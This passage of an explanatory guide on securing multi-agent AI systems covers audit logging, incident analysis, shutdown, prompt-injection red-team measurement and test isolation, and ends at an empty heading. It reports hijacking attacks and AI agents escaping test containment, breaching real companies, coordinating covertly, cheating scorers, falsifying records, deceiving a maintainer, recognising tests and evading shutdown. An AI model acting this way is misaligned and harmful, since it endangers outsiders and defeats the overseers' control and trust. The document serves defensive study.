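The manufacturer would gain more by giving its checkers different evidence, such as the original invoice, than by adding votes. The six agencies similarly recommend confirming critical details against multiple sources.

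### Reconstructing a decision from the logs

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners cared about whether an agent had permission and about working out afterwards what it had done. Separate logs for each agent make this difficult in a network. The agencies recommend a unified audit log of all interactions between agents.

To investigate the fraudulent payment, an auditor would start with the bank transfer and work backwards.

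| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Which task led to the transfer? | One task number that appears in every agent's entries |
| What information did each agent have? | The exact text its model received, with the versions of the model and its instructions |
| Where did each claim come from? | A link from "account verified" to the supplier's email |
| What did each agent do? | Every message and tool call, with its details, time and result |
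| Who gave it authority? | The chain of permissions |
| Who approved the payment? | Each decision, and the information the approver saw |

The log must keep the original text because running the agents again may produce different results. It should also separate what an agent did from what it said it did. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues built a recorder that captures the actual tool calls instead of the agent's description of them. When an agent makes a file from several others, the recorder keeps the sources of all of them, so it would still connect the auditor's file to the full invoice rows. If its records are incomplete, it reports the action as unknown instead of allowed. In tests, the system detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so violations may have occurred even when it reports none.

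An agent that can write to the log can also destroy evidence or insert false entries. The agencies therefore advise isolating agents from the logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. These measures would have protected the firewall logs in the agencies' example of the update agent. The software between the model and its tools can write the entries instead of the agent. It can also add a digital fingerprint of the previous entry to each new one, so that an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next entry. An attacker who controls this software could recalculate every fingerprint, so the manufacturer should regularly save the latest one on a separate system.

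A detailed log also creates risks. It contains bank details and contract terms, so the manufacturer must restrict who can read it. It also contains the attacker's text, which could mislead an agent checking the log for suspicious behaviour. The agencies note that such logs can be long, repetitive and hard to interpret, and recommend both automated analysis and human review.

### Finding the causes of a failure

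Logs record what happened, but not why the network allowed it. The agencies recommend two related methods for finding causes. Engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), or its security-focused version, STPA-Sec, to look for unsafe control actions in a design before the system is built. Investigators can use Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST) after an incident.

A CAST investigator first describes the loss and the events that led to it, then draws a diagram of who controlled what. For each controller, including the people involved, the investigator asks what it was responsible for, what information it had, and why its action seemed right at the time. The investigator then looks for weaknesses that involve several controllers and recommends changes. For the fraudulent invoice, the analysis might find the following:

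| Controller | Responsibility | Why control failed |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Report what the supplier claims | Nothing required it to label claims as unverified |
| Coordinator | Deal with the conflict between the two bank accounts | It received the supplier's claim as a fact |
| Checking agent | Check the payment independently | It saw only what the coordinator forwarded |
| Payment tool | Make authorised payments | No rule compared the account with the register |
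| Designers | Decide which conflicts must stop a payment | They relied on a model to notice the conflict |

The intake agent made the first mistake, but replacing its model would leave the other four weaknesses in place. STPA might have revealed before deployment that the payment tool needed a rule. If it did, the CAST investigator should also ask why nobody added it.

CAST explains a loss without assigning blame, so it does not settle who must bear the £4,200 cost or answer to a regulator. The agencies advise organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. The manufacturer should do this before deployment, because after a fraud the vendor, the engineers and the purchasing department would each have reason to blame another part of the network.

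### Shutting down a compromised network

The agencies recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. An employee can then decide whether to restore them or shut down more of the network. Suppose monitoring software detects that payments have suddenly tripled. If the network kept running during a 15-minute wait for an employee, it would take about 31 more actions at its normal rate of 1,000 in an eight-hour day, or about 94 at triple that rate.

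The agencies call for containment, rollback and rehearsed incident response, but do not prescribe a sequence. The manufacturer could proceed in this order:

1. Revoke credentials. The manufacturer cancels the payments agent's key and all permissions that depend on it. This comes first because it works even if the agent ignores an order to stop, or if a thief is using the key from another computer.
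2. Stop delegated tasks. Work that an agent has handed to others can continue without it. Operators cancel queued payments, stop sub-agents and scheduled triggers, and ask other companies to cancel any outstanding requests to their agents.
3. Quarantine memory. Operators copy the agents' notes, messages and shared documents for the investigation, then block access to the originals. Deleting them would destroy evidence, while leaving them available could compromise the agents again after a restart.
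4. Restore a known state. Operators reload approved versions of the software, instructions, tool definitions and memory, and issue new keys.

The last step requires knowing when the attack began. If a false note entered the memory on Monday and the manufacturer discovers it on Thursday, Wednesday's backup also contains the note. Sunday's backup is clean but lacks several days of genuine updates, which an employee would have to check and add back using the log. The restored agents would also have no record of payments they made after Sunday, so they may pay the same invoices again unless someone first compares their records with the bank statement.

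The shutdown controls should not depend on the agents' cooperation. The agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown. They also recommend designing systems so that some functions keep working when others fail. For example, if the records agent is unaffected, it could keep answering questions while employees make urgent payments by hand. The manufacturer should rehearse this, since its staff may be out of practice at paying invoices without the network.

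### Actions that nobody can undo

Restoring the agents does not recover the £4,200. The bank may be able to recall a recent transfer, but the criminal may already have moved the money. Revoking the records agent's credentials prevents further leaks but cannot retrieve any confidential prices it has already sent to a competitor.

A delay can make some actions reversible for a while. The payment tool could hold the first payment to a new bank account for 24 hours and notify the supplier using the contact details already on file. The real supplier could then object before the money left. Without that message, the delay would achieve little, because probably nobody would learn anything new while waiting. Software can also keep deleted files for a month or hold outgoing emails for a few minutes.

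The best response to harm may be a matter of judgement. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), 30 people watched videos of agents trying to reduce harm they had caused, such as the effects of sending a spam email. They compared two agents' responses at a time and chose the one that should have happened. Apologising to every recipient might help, or it might only add another unwanted email. A person or a separate system should handle such repairs, because a compromised agent could make them only with the access that the manufacturer has just revoked.

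The choice of which 5% of actions an employee reviews should also depend on how easily each action can be reversed. The manufacturer has a better chance of recovering £5,000 from a long-standing supplier than £50 from an unknown account. Changing a supplier's bank account in the register moves no money, but it can redirect every later payment to that supplier. If the manufacturer ranked actions only by amount, the employee would review the £5,000 payment and might never see the £50 payment or the account change.

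## What security tests of agents measure

So far, the manufacturer has had to guess how often an attack on its purchasing network would succeed. Red teaming, the authorised attempt to make a system fail, can replace some of those guesses with measurements. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. However, published rates for one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, range from 0.5% to 83%, so a buyer needs to know how the testers measured them.

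### The parts of a hijacking test

A hijacking test checks whether text planted in an agent's input can divert the agent from its user's task. It has four parts, which for the purchasing network might be:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Legitimate task | Process a £4,200 invoice from a known supplier |
| Hostile content | A note in the attachment claiming that the accounts team has verified a new bank account |
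| Attacker's goal | A payment of £4,200 to that account |
| Scoring rule | The attack succeeds if the simulated payment tool receives a request to pay that account |

If a test included no legitimate task, an agent that refused all work would get a perfect score. Testers should also run the task without the hostile content, because an agent that cannot process an honest invoice may also fail to process a fraudulent one, whether or not it detects the fraud.

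The scoring rule can change the result considerably. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) counted both the attacks that agents completed and those they attempted. An agent running on GPT-4o completed 66% of the attacks but attempted 92%. A more skilled agent that was just as easy to mislead would have done more damage.

Strict scoring rules can also hide near misses. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if the agent called the right tool with every number exactly right. Under that rule, a payment of £4,199 to the attacker instead of £4,200 would count as a failed attack.

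### The US evaluation of January 2025

An early government test showed how much the result depends on the attacks used. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent running on the October 2024 release of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI ran the tests in AgentDojo, an open-source framework with simulated tools for office work, travel, messaging and banking.

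The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside, so that an attack could not score well just by exploiting a quirk of one task. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. Because the model was the same throughout, the 11% rate mainly reflected the age of the earlier attacks.

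CAISI also repeated attacks, because a model's responses vary. Across five attacker goals, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. It would have reached nearly 100% if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success. The 80% rate suggests that some goals were easy to achieve, while attempts at others almost always failed.

The five goals also differed in how much harm they would cause. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to steal a user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. CAISI therefore recommends looking at the result for each goal as well as the average. This advice still applies, although newer models have replaced the one CAISI tested.

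### A competition against 13 models

The security company Gray Swan later invited the public to attack 13 models, with support from the UK institute and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 participants. A participant wrote text for one email, file or web page that an agent would read. In most scenarios, the attack had to trigger a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final response to the user.

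Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3.2% of attempts, and hijacked every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that more capable models were not uniformly safer, so the manufacturer cannot choose a secure model by its general ability scores.

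These rates include many attempts that participants didn't submit for judging, since they could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit. They submitted only 67,634 attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5's low rate also doesn't show how widely it was vulnerable. Participants found at least one successful attack against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

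Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for attacks that must succeed in a single turn, because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, but they can reuse their best attack, while the competition's rates also count failed drafts. When the researchers reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in the competition, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 8.5% of all attempts against it during the competition.

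The rerun also showed that an attack's success on a new model depends on which model it had already beaten. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten the weaker Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A vendor's test that uses attacks collected from weak models is therefore poor evidence that its product is secure, even if the product passes.

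*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports a similar overall success rate from an earlier competition. Over 60,000 of 1.8 million attacks on 22 models succeeded, about 3.3%. The two competitions had different goals and models, so the similar rates are not evidence that security did not change between them.

### A realistic but closed environment

Agents that operate a computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard are harder to test safely. A hijacked agent on the live internet could harm strangers, but a test with only a few simulated tools would leave out much of what the agent normally encounters. RedTeamCUA combines a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from its host, with private copies of a file-sharing service, a forum and a chat service. Testers can restore the virtual machine to a saved state after each trial.

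Liao and colleagues planted attacks by writing directly to the websites' databases, but only in places where ordinary users can post text. For example, a forum comment about installing software might tell the agent to delete a security folder first. They combined 9 legitimate tasks with 24 attacker goals and wrote each task and each attack in two ways, which gave 864 cases (9 × 24 × 2 × 2).

One test of computer-use agents ran each case three times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. This gives a higher success rate than single attempts would. For example, an attack with an independent 20% chance of working in each run would succeed at least once in three runs about 49% of the time. By this measure, attacks succeeded in 42.9% of cases against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% against OpenAI's Operator.

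Operator asks for confirmation before critical actions, and its low rate of successful attacks depended on the researchers' assumption that a user would stop any attack that triggered a request. When the researchers approved every request instead, the rate rose to 30.9%. With real users, it would probably fall between the two, because people often approve dangerous requests.

In most of these trials, the agent started on the page that contained the attack. The researchers also chose 50 tasks on which attacks had worked especially well and made the agents find the page themselves. This cut the attack success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet on those tasks from 100% to 50%, partly because the agent often got lost. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely got lost, and attacks on it succeeded in 38 of 46 tasks (83%). Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, recognised the attack in half of the 50 tasks and fell for it in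 the other half.

The rates of 0.5% and 83% for Claude Opus 4.5 are compatible. The 0.5% is an average over every attempt in the competition, including bad ones, while the 83% comes from tasks that the researchers picked because attacks on them had already worked. Neither rate estimates how often the manufacturer's network would pay a fraudulent invoice.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the manufacturer runs 300 independent trials and no attack succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At *p* = 1%, that chance is about 5%, so a rate of 1% is still just plausible by the usual 5% threshold. If no attack succeeds in *n* trials, the highest plausible rate is roughly 3/*n*.

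Even a 1% success rate matters if an attacker can easily make many attempts. With 100 independent attempts, the attacker would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

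The manufacturer would need about 30,000 clean trials to be reasonably confident that 100 emails would have no more than a 1% chance of causing a fraudulent payment. The trials must also be independent, which is difficult to arrange. If the 300 trials repeat ten attack texts 30 times each, and the outcome depends only on the text, the manufacturer has effectively run ten trials. The highest plausible rate is then about 26%.

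Dziemian and colleagues put the rate of successful attacks on agents that use tools at 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is narrow because there were so many attempts, but it doesn't reflect uncertainty about whether other attackers would have written better attacks.

### Attackers who learn from failure

The calculation assumes that the attacker's hundredth email is no better than the first, but a real attacker can study each failure and revise the next email. *AutoPI* (2026) says a fixed set of attacks measures robustness to a "frozen distribution", which an adaptive attacker has no reason to follow.

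Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, measured the difference on 1,024 browsing tasks. They first tried an existing injection on each task, usually one from a real website. When it failed, AI models examined what the agent had done and rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts per task, including the first. The table compares their results with what 64 independent attempts would achieve if every attempt on every task had the same chance of success as the first.

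| Target | Success on first attempt | Expected within 64 independent attempts | Measured within 64 adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |

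The simple calculation underestimated the attack success rate for six of the seven models. It overestimated the rate for Claude Sonnet 5, probably because a few tasks were easy to attack and every rewrite failed on many others. Ranking the models by their results on fixed attacks was also misleading. GPT-5.5 had the lowest attack success rate on the first attempt, but after the attacks were adapted, its rate was more than twice Claude Sonnet 5's.

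Success rates also depended on the attacker's goal. Adaptive attacks against Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 41% of cases when they only had to distort the agent's answer, and in 8% when they had to change something, such as a file or a message. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 29%. The lower figures are more relevant to the payments agent, because a payment changes something, and the higher ones to the intake agent, which only writes summaries.

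Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, varied the attacker's ability. Their attacking software ran 16 agents in teams of two. The agents shared notes and could test up to 320 texts against a target in each of 100 scenarios. Three weaker Gemini models failed to hijack Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 attempts, although another table in the paper gives one of them a success rate of about 1%. A manufacturer that saw no successes in 100 scenarios might conclude that the true rate was below about 3%. But when Gemini 4 Argon itself was the attacker, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 with the full budget.

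These results may overstate the danger to finished products. The researchers switched off the filters that normally protect Gemini models. The attacks also aimed at harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as recording a health measurement during a tutoring booking, and a model might resist a request for a fraudulent payment more strongly. In a smaller test with the filters on, an adaptive attacker succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

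Automated attackers can also bias comparisons between models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan tested the Beam model by replaying 85 real agent sessions with attacks from its own red-teaming agent. Gray Swan had trained that agent against Claude models, so the report advises caution in comparing models. A low attack success rate may mean that a model is secure, or only that the attacker had little training against it.

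### A joint exercise by AI safety institutes

Official testers have also tried to agree on how to judge an agent's behaviour. Institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission ran a joint exercise, whose results appeared in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Their group, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has since changed its name to refer to measurement and evaluation.

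Singapore led tests in nine languages that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger of two anonymous models passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%.

These scores measure more than resistance to attack. Some tasks contained planted instructions, others openly asked the agent to do something harmful, and others were honest requests with a hidden risk. An agent failed if it refused an honest task, and on some tasks it also failed if it could not operate the tools. Agents failed to carry out about 30% of the honest tasks in English, so low scores partly reflect a lack of skill. Sometimes an agent copied a planted instruction as ordinary text without treating it as a command,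 and the testers concluded that the tests needed more realistic injections.

The exercise also tested whether two AI models could replace human judges. One disagreed with people about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and both tended to be too lenient in most languages. In the statistics above, if a judge missed a quarter of successful attacks, 300 trials with no detected successes would be consistent with a true rate of about 1.3% instead of 1%. The manufacturer can avoid this problem for payments by having software check the bank account, but it would need people to judge whether a summary was misleading.

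A separate set of UK-led cyber security tests measured how well two models could solve hacking puzzles. A low score means the agent is a poor attacker, not that it is hard to hijack. The testers found that faults in the virtual machines had affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed. They recommend checking that a task can be solved before interpreting a failure.

### Testing the whole network

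Each of these tests targeted a single agent. To test a network, testers must first decide where the attack enters. In the purchasing network, outsiders can write only to the intake agent's inbox, so a realistic test starts there. *AutoPI* also counts stored memories and messages from sub-agents as data that an agent should not take instructions from. Testers could therefore assume that the attacker already controls the intake agent and plant text in its messages to the coordinator. With five agents, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible combinations of compromised agents to start from.

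The testers also have to let the agents interact. Suppose that in separate tests, fraudulent notes mislead the intake agent 20% of the time, the coordinator 30% and the checking agent 50%. If the three results are independent, a note misleads all three agents 3% of the time (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5). If the notes that mislead the intake agent always mislead the other two, the rate is 20%. Separate tests cannot show which rate is closer to the real one. They also give the coordinator text that the testers wrote, while in the real network it receives what the intake agent wrote after reading the email.

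Many tests stop too early to detect harm in a network. Kurakin and colleagues scored only the model's next response after it read the attack, and the competition gave each agent one turn. The fraudulent invoice passes through several agents before any money is paid, so a test that stopped at the intake agent's summary would record no payment. A false note in memory might cause harm a month later. Testers should run the network until it pays or rejects the invoice, then give it a genuine invoice from the same supplier.

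Finally, they need a way to count harm. If one email misleads four agents and causes one payment, a tester could report one success, four compromised agents or a loss of £4,200. Experiments on how attacks spread count affected agents, but the manufacturer cares more about money and leaked contracts. Suppose 2% of attacks cause a single £4,200 payment, while 0.5% change a bank account in the supplier register and redirect £200,000 of later payments. The expected loss per attempt is £84 from the single payment and £1,000 from the rarer account change.

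### Agents that recognise a test

A test is also misleading if agents behave differently when they detect it. Seah and colleagues found signs in at least seven English-language cases that an agent knew it was in a simulation. One agent had to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US social security number. It complied, but described the work as an exercise with a fictional character and warned against misusing such simulations. The researchers attribute much of this awareness to unrealistic tools, although in some cases, including this one, it seemed to arise without any clue from them.

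In this example, recognising the simulation may have made the agent look less safe than it would be in real use. The opposite error is more dangerous for the manufacturer. If an agent recognises 90% of trials as tests and always behaves well in them, only 30 of 300 clean trials provide information about its normal behaviour. The highest plausible success rate is then about 10%, not 1%.

Realistic tasks and tools make agents less likely to recognise that they are being tested. The manufacturer could use copies of old invoices with the names changed, and avoid bank accounts such as 12345678 or suppliers called "Test Company". It could also run matched trials that differ only in how artificial they look. A large difference in behaviour would suggest that the agents had recognised a test. Similar behaviour would be weaker evidence that they had not, because they might have recognised both versions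 as tests.

Testers can search an agent's written reasoning for remarks about a simulation, but an agent may recognise a test without writing anything about it. The seven cases come from older, unnamed models and are too few to estimate how often current models do so.

### What a pass allows

A pass applies only to the network tested, with its particular models, instructions, tools and permissions. The vendor should be able to state the result in one sentence, such as "In 300 trials, an attacker with 150 attempts per invoice never caused a payment to an unregistered account." An attack success rate is of little use for comparing products without the number of trials, the number of attempts the attacker was allowed and what counted as a successful attack.

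Such a result could justify letting the agent pay known suppliers up to £500 instead of only drafting payments. If the true success rate of attacks were 1% per emailed invoice and criminals sent 100 a month, the expected loss would be at most £500 a month. The manufacturer might accept that, but it should also keep the daily limit on payments because a better attacker could make the rate much higher.

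Passing the test does not justify removing the software rule that rejects unregistered bank accounts. The attacks may have misled the agents every time and failed only because of that rule. To find out, the testers could switch the rule off in the simulated environment and repeat the trials.

The manufacturer should test its network again after changing a model, a tool or a permission, and whenever stronger attacking models become available.

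## Isolating agents during tests

If the manufacturer tests its agents with the rule against unregistered bank accounts switched off, the test is safe only when the payment tool cannot reach a real bank. AI developers run a similar risk when they measure how well a model can hack. They turn off the filters that normally block attacks, give the agent a target, and rely on the test environment to protect everyone else. In 2026, agents in such tests broke into real companies' systems.

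### What isolation must guarantee

An isolated test environment has to meet four conditions. A test of the purchasing network could fail each of them.

| Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| No unintended network access | An agent emails a real supplier about an invented invoice |
| No real credentials | A bank key left in a settings file lets the payments agent send real money |
| No unplanned channel between agents | Agents in one trial leave notes in a shared folder, and agents in the next trial read them |
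| A reliable stop | An employee halts the coordinator, but its sub-agents keep working |

A computer without an internet connection may still reach the internet through an internal service that has one. Unplanned channels between agents also make the statistics unreliable, because 300 trials are not independent if their agents share notes. The mechanism for stopping the agents must work without their cooperation and reach every running copy, and somebody on duty needs the authority to use it.

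### Containers, virtual machines, networks and simulations

Engineers usually combine several methods of isolation.

| Method | How it separates the agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The operating system gives the agent's program its own files and processes | All containers on a computer share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so one flaw there can expose the whole computer |
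| Virtual machine | The agent runs on a simulated computer with its own operating system | It needs more computing power, and the software that runs it can also have flaws |
| Separate network | Firewalls block connections, or no connection exists | Every permitted connection is a possible way out |
| Full simulation | Software imitates all outside systems | It includes only what its designers thought of |

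Containers and virtual machines protect the computer that runs the agent, but an agent with an open internet connection can still harm people outside the test, so testers also have to control its network access. Even a full simulation needs these barriers, because the software that imitates the internet runs on a real computer.

Containment makes a test less realistic. An agent that cannot download a common hacking tool may score low only because it lacks the tool, and its developer may then release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. A simulation can supply the tool, but agents may notice that it is artificial. Testers can compromise by giving agents stored copies of web pages or access to a few approved sites, though each approved site needs the same scrutiny as any other connection.

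### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Each run had its own container with no direct internet connection. Agents could fetch software packages from an internal service, and many runs shared one credential for it. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents left messages for each other through this service and used previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. There they found working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed. By 13 July 2026 they had run code on Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

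Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were in separate test runs and OpenAI had intended no channels between them, but a single message board connected them all. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all task assignments while it was active.

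Most of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, while METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

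OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the tests. In late May, a team noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym and to the board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After the package service failed on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it. The company removed the agents' access and restricted the service. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents had a new board the next day.

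Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the breach began. OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs that day, but did not stop all training and use of the main model involved until 25 July. Staff found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July. OpenAI is unlikely to have staged the breach, because Hugging Face announced it before OpenAI had identified the attacker. Some commentators asked whether AI companies had staged such incidents to show off their models, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

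The agents also tried to falsify their own records. METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, although OpenAI says no attempt it observed altered the logs its scorers and monitors see. METR's evidence is limited because it relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, its data lacked a small part of the activity, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published text. METR says that, except where noted, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions.

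### Open connections at a contractor

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own test records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 runs led to breaches at three organisations. The runs used test environments built by Irregular, a security company that tests models for several AI developers. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open.

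In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

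Models from other developers ran in the same faulty set-up. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. It guessed a password in one case and found credentials in public online repositories in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* reports that Meta also blamed a configuration error by the testing firm for a breach by its Muse Spark 1.1 model. OpenAI's models were also involved in Irregular's tests, but the Hugging Face incident began in OpenAI's own environment.

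TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* describes the Gemini cases as escapes. Irregular rejects this description, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), and Anthropic's account supports Irregular, because a model with an open connection does not have to break out. Irregular says it told the developers in late July, but Google's cases became public only on 18 September. The Record reports that Irregular's published findings did not give the total number of incidents, so outsiders cannot tell whether there are more cases.

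Anthropic first considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models, because the models had described the systems they attacked as simulated. In a later assessment, it says it should not have relied so heavily on those statements. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

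Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. The assessment adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search missed. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran seven models on two simulated networks, where each agent had to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI left the internet connection open on purpose. Its *Incident Report* says that it wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, and that agents needed to download tools. AISI also switched off the developers' filters against cyber attacks.

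| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created false identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But AISI acknowledges that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

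The virtual machines protected AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them, but they did not protect strangers on the internet. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had set up. Separating the virtual machines from each other could not have closed this unplanned channel, because it ran through the open internet. The channel also meant that the runs were not fully independent, so the percentages in the table are only rough guides. Even if the other five models' 44 clean runs had been independent runs of one model, they would be compatible with a true rate of almost 7%.

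AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and ended every run within an hour. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran.

Developers trust AISI, a government body, to test their models with the filters switched off, so it can use more dangerous versions than the public can. Its tests therefore need at least as much containment as the developers' own. The people the agents tried to deceive had not agreed to take part, and the test's public purpose would not have reduced the harm if the maintainer had approved the code.

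### What simulations can replace

In September 2026, AISI reported on tests run entirely in simulation. An agent that attacks an outsider in such a test reaches only software imitating that outsider, so nobody's safety depends on a stranger rejecting the agent's code. But the designers have to anticipate which outsiders an agent might target. AISI had not expected agents to target real people, so a simulation it built before July might not have included a maintainer for them to deceive.

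Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident shows how hard simulated tests are to interpret. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet. However, Mythos 5 had made the same statement during the real incident, when it was false. A simulation can show that newer models behave better under the same conditions, but not how often they would harm a real company.

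### Three kinds of cause

The incidents had different mixtures of set-up errors, deliberate choices and misconduct by the agents.

| Incident | Errors in the set-up | Deliberate choices | Agents' own conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Unknown flaws in a shared service; impossible tasks | Filters off; a shared credential | Broke through barriers and organised cheating |
| Tests at Irregular | Open internet connection; a fictional target with a real company's name | Filters off | In some runs, attacked despite signs that the target was real |
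| AISI | Some prompts made the task appear impossible within its limits | Filters off; internet access | Tried to deceive real people |

AISI's results are the best evidence that agents' conduct is a separate cause from internet access. Every run had internet access, but agents misused it in only 10 of 122. Faulty tasks do not fully explain those ten, because some of the agents had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Access still determines whether misconduct can hurt anyone. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

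Training may partly explain this conduct. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, and that this behaviour increased during one of the runs that produced the main model in the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model in 80 environments where cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less.

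### Changes to test practice

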